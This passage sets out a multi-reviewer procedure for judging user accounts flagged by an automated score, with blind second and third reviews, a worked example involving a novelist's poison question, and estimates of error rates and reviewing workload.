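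6. A second reviewer receives the accounts that the first one condemned and an equal number that the first one cleared, in a new order and without the verdicts or scores. If the two disagree, a third reviewer decides, also without knowing the earlier verdicts. This reduces false alarms and keeps reviewers from becoming more confident just because a colleague agrees. The evidence is from people who matched faces.

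7. The company records the final verdict with all the ratings, the score, any changes and the reasons for them. Once it has enough confirmed cases, it can use the formula instead of a majority to combine the ratings with the score. That step relies on Phillips and colleagues' results with pairs of faces.

For example, the account with the highest automated score may belong to a user who asked what dose of a poison would kill an adult. The first reviewer, who hasn't yet seen the score, finds the plot of a novel in earlier messages and gives the account 2 out of 6 for breaking the rule. The reviewer then sees the score, rereads the conversation, finds nothing new and leaves the rating unchanged. If a second reviewer happens to receive the account and also clears it, the record will show two independent judgements that disagree with the score. The record would also show if the first reviewer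 had raised the rating to 5 for no reason except the score.

If every reviewer catches 90% of guilty users and condemns 10% of innocent ones, a single reviewer would miss 40 of 400 guilty users and condemn 160 of 1,600 innocent ones over 100 batches. If reviewers make errors independently and a majority decides disagreements, the procedure would miss about 30 guilty users and condemn about 37 innocent ones. If half of the innocent users whom one reviewer condemns would be condemned by all of them, the procedure would condemn about 90.

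Each batch would take about 41 readings instead of 20. The company could avoid about eight of these by not sending cleared accounts to the second reviewer, but that reviewer would then know that a colleague had already decided against every account they received.
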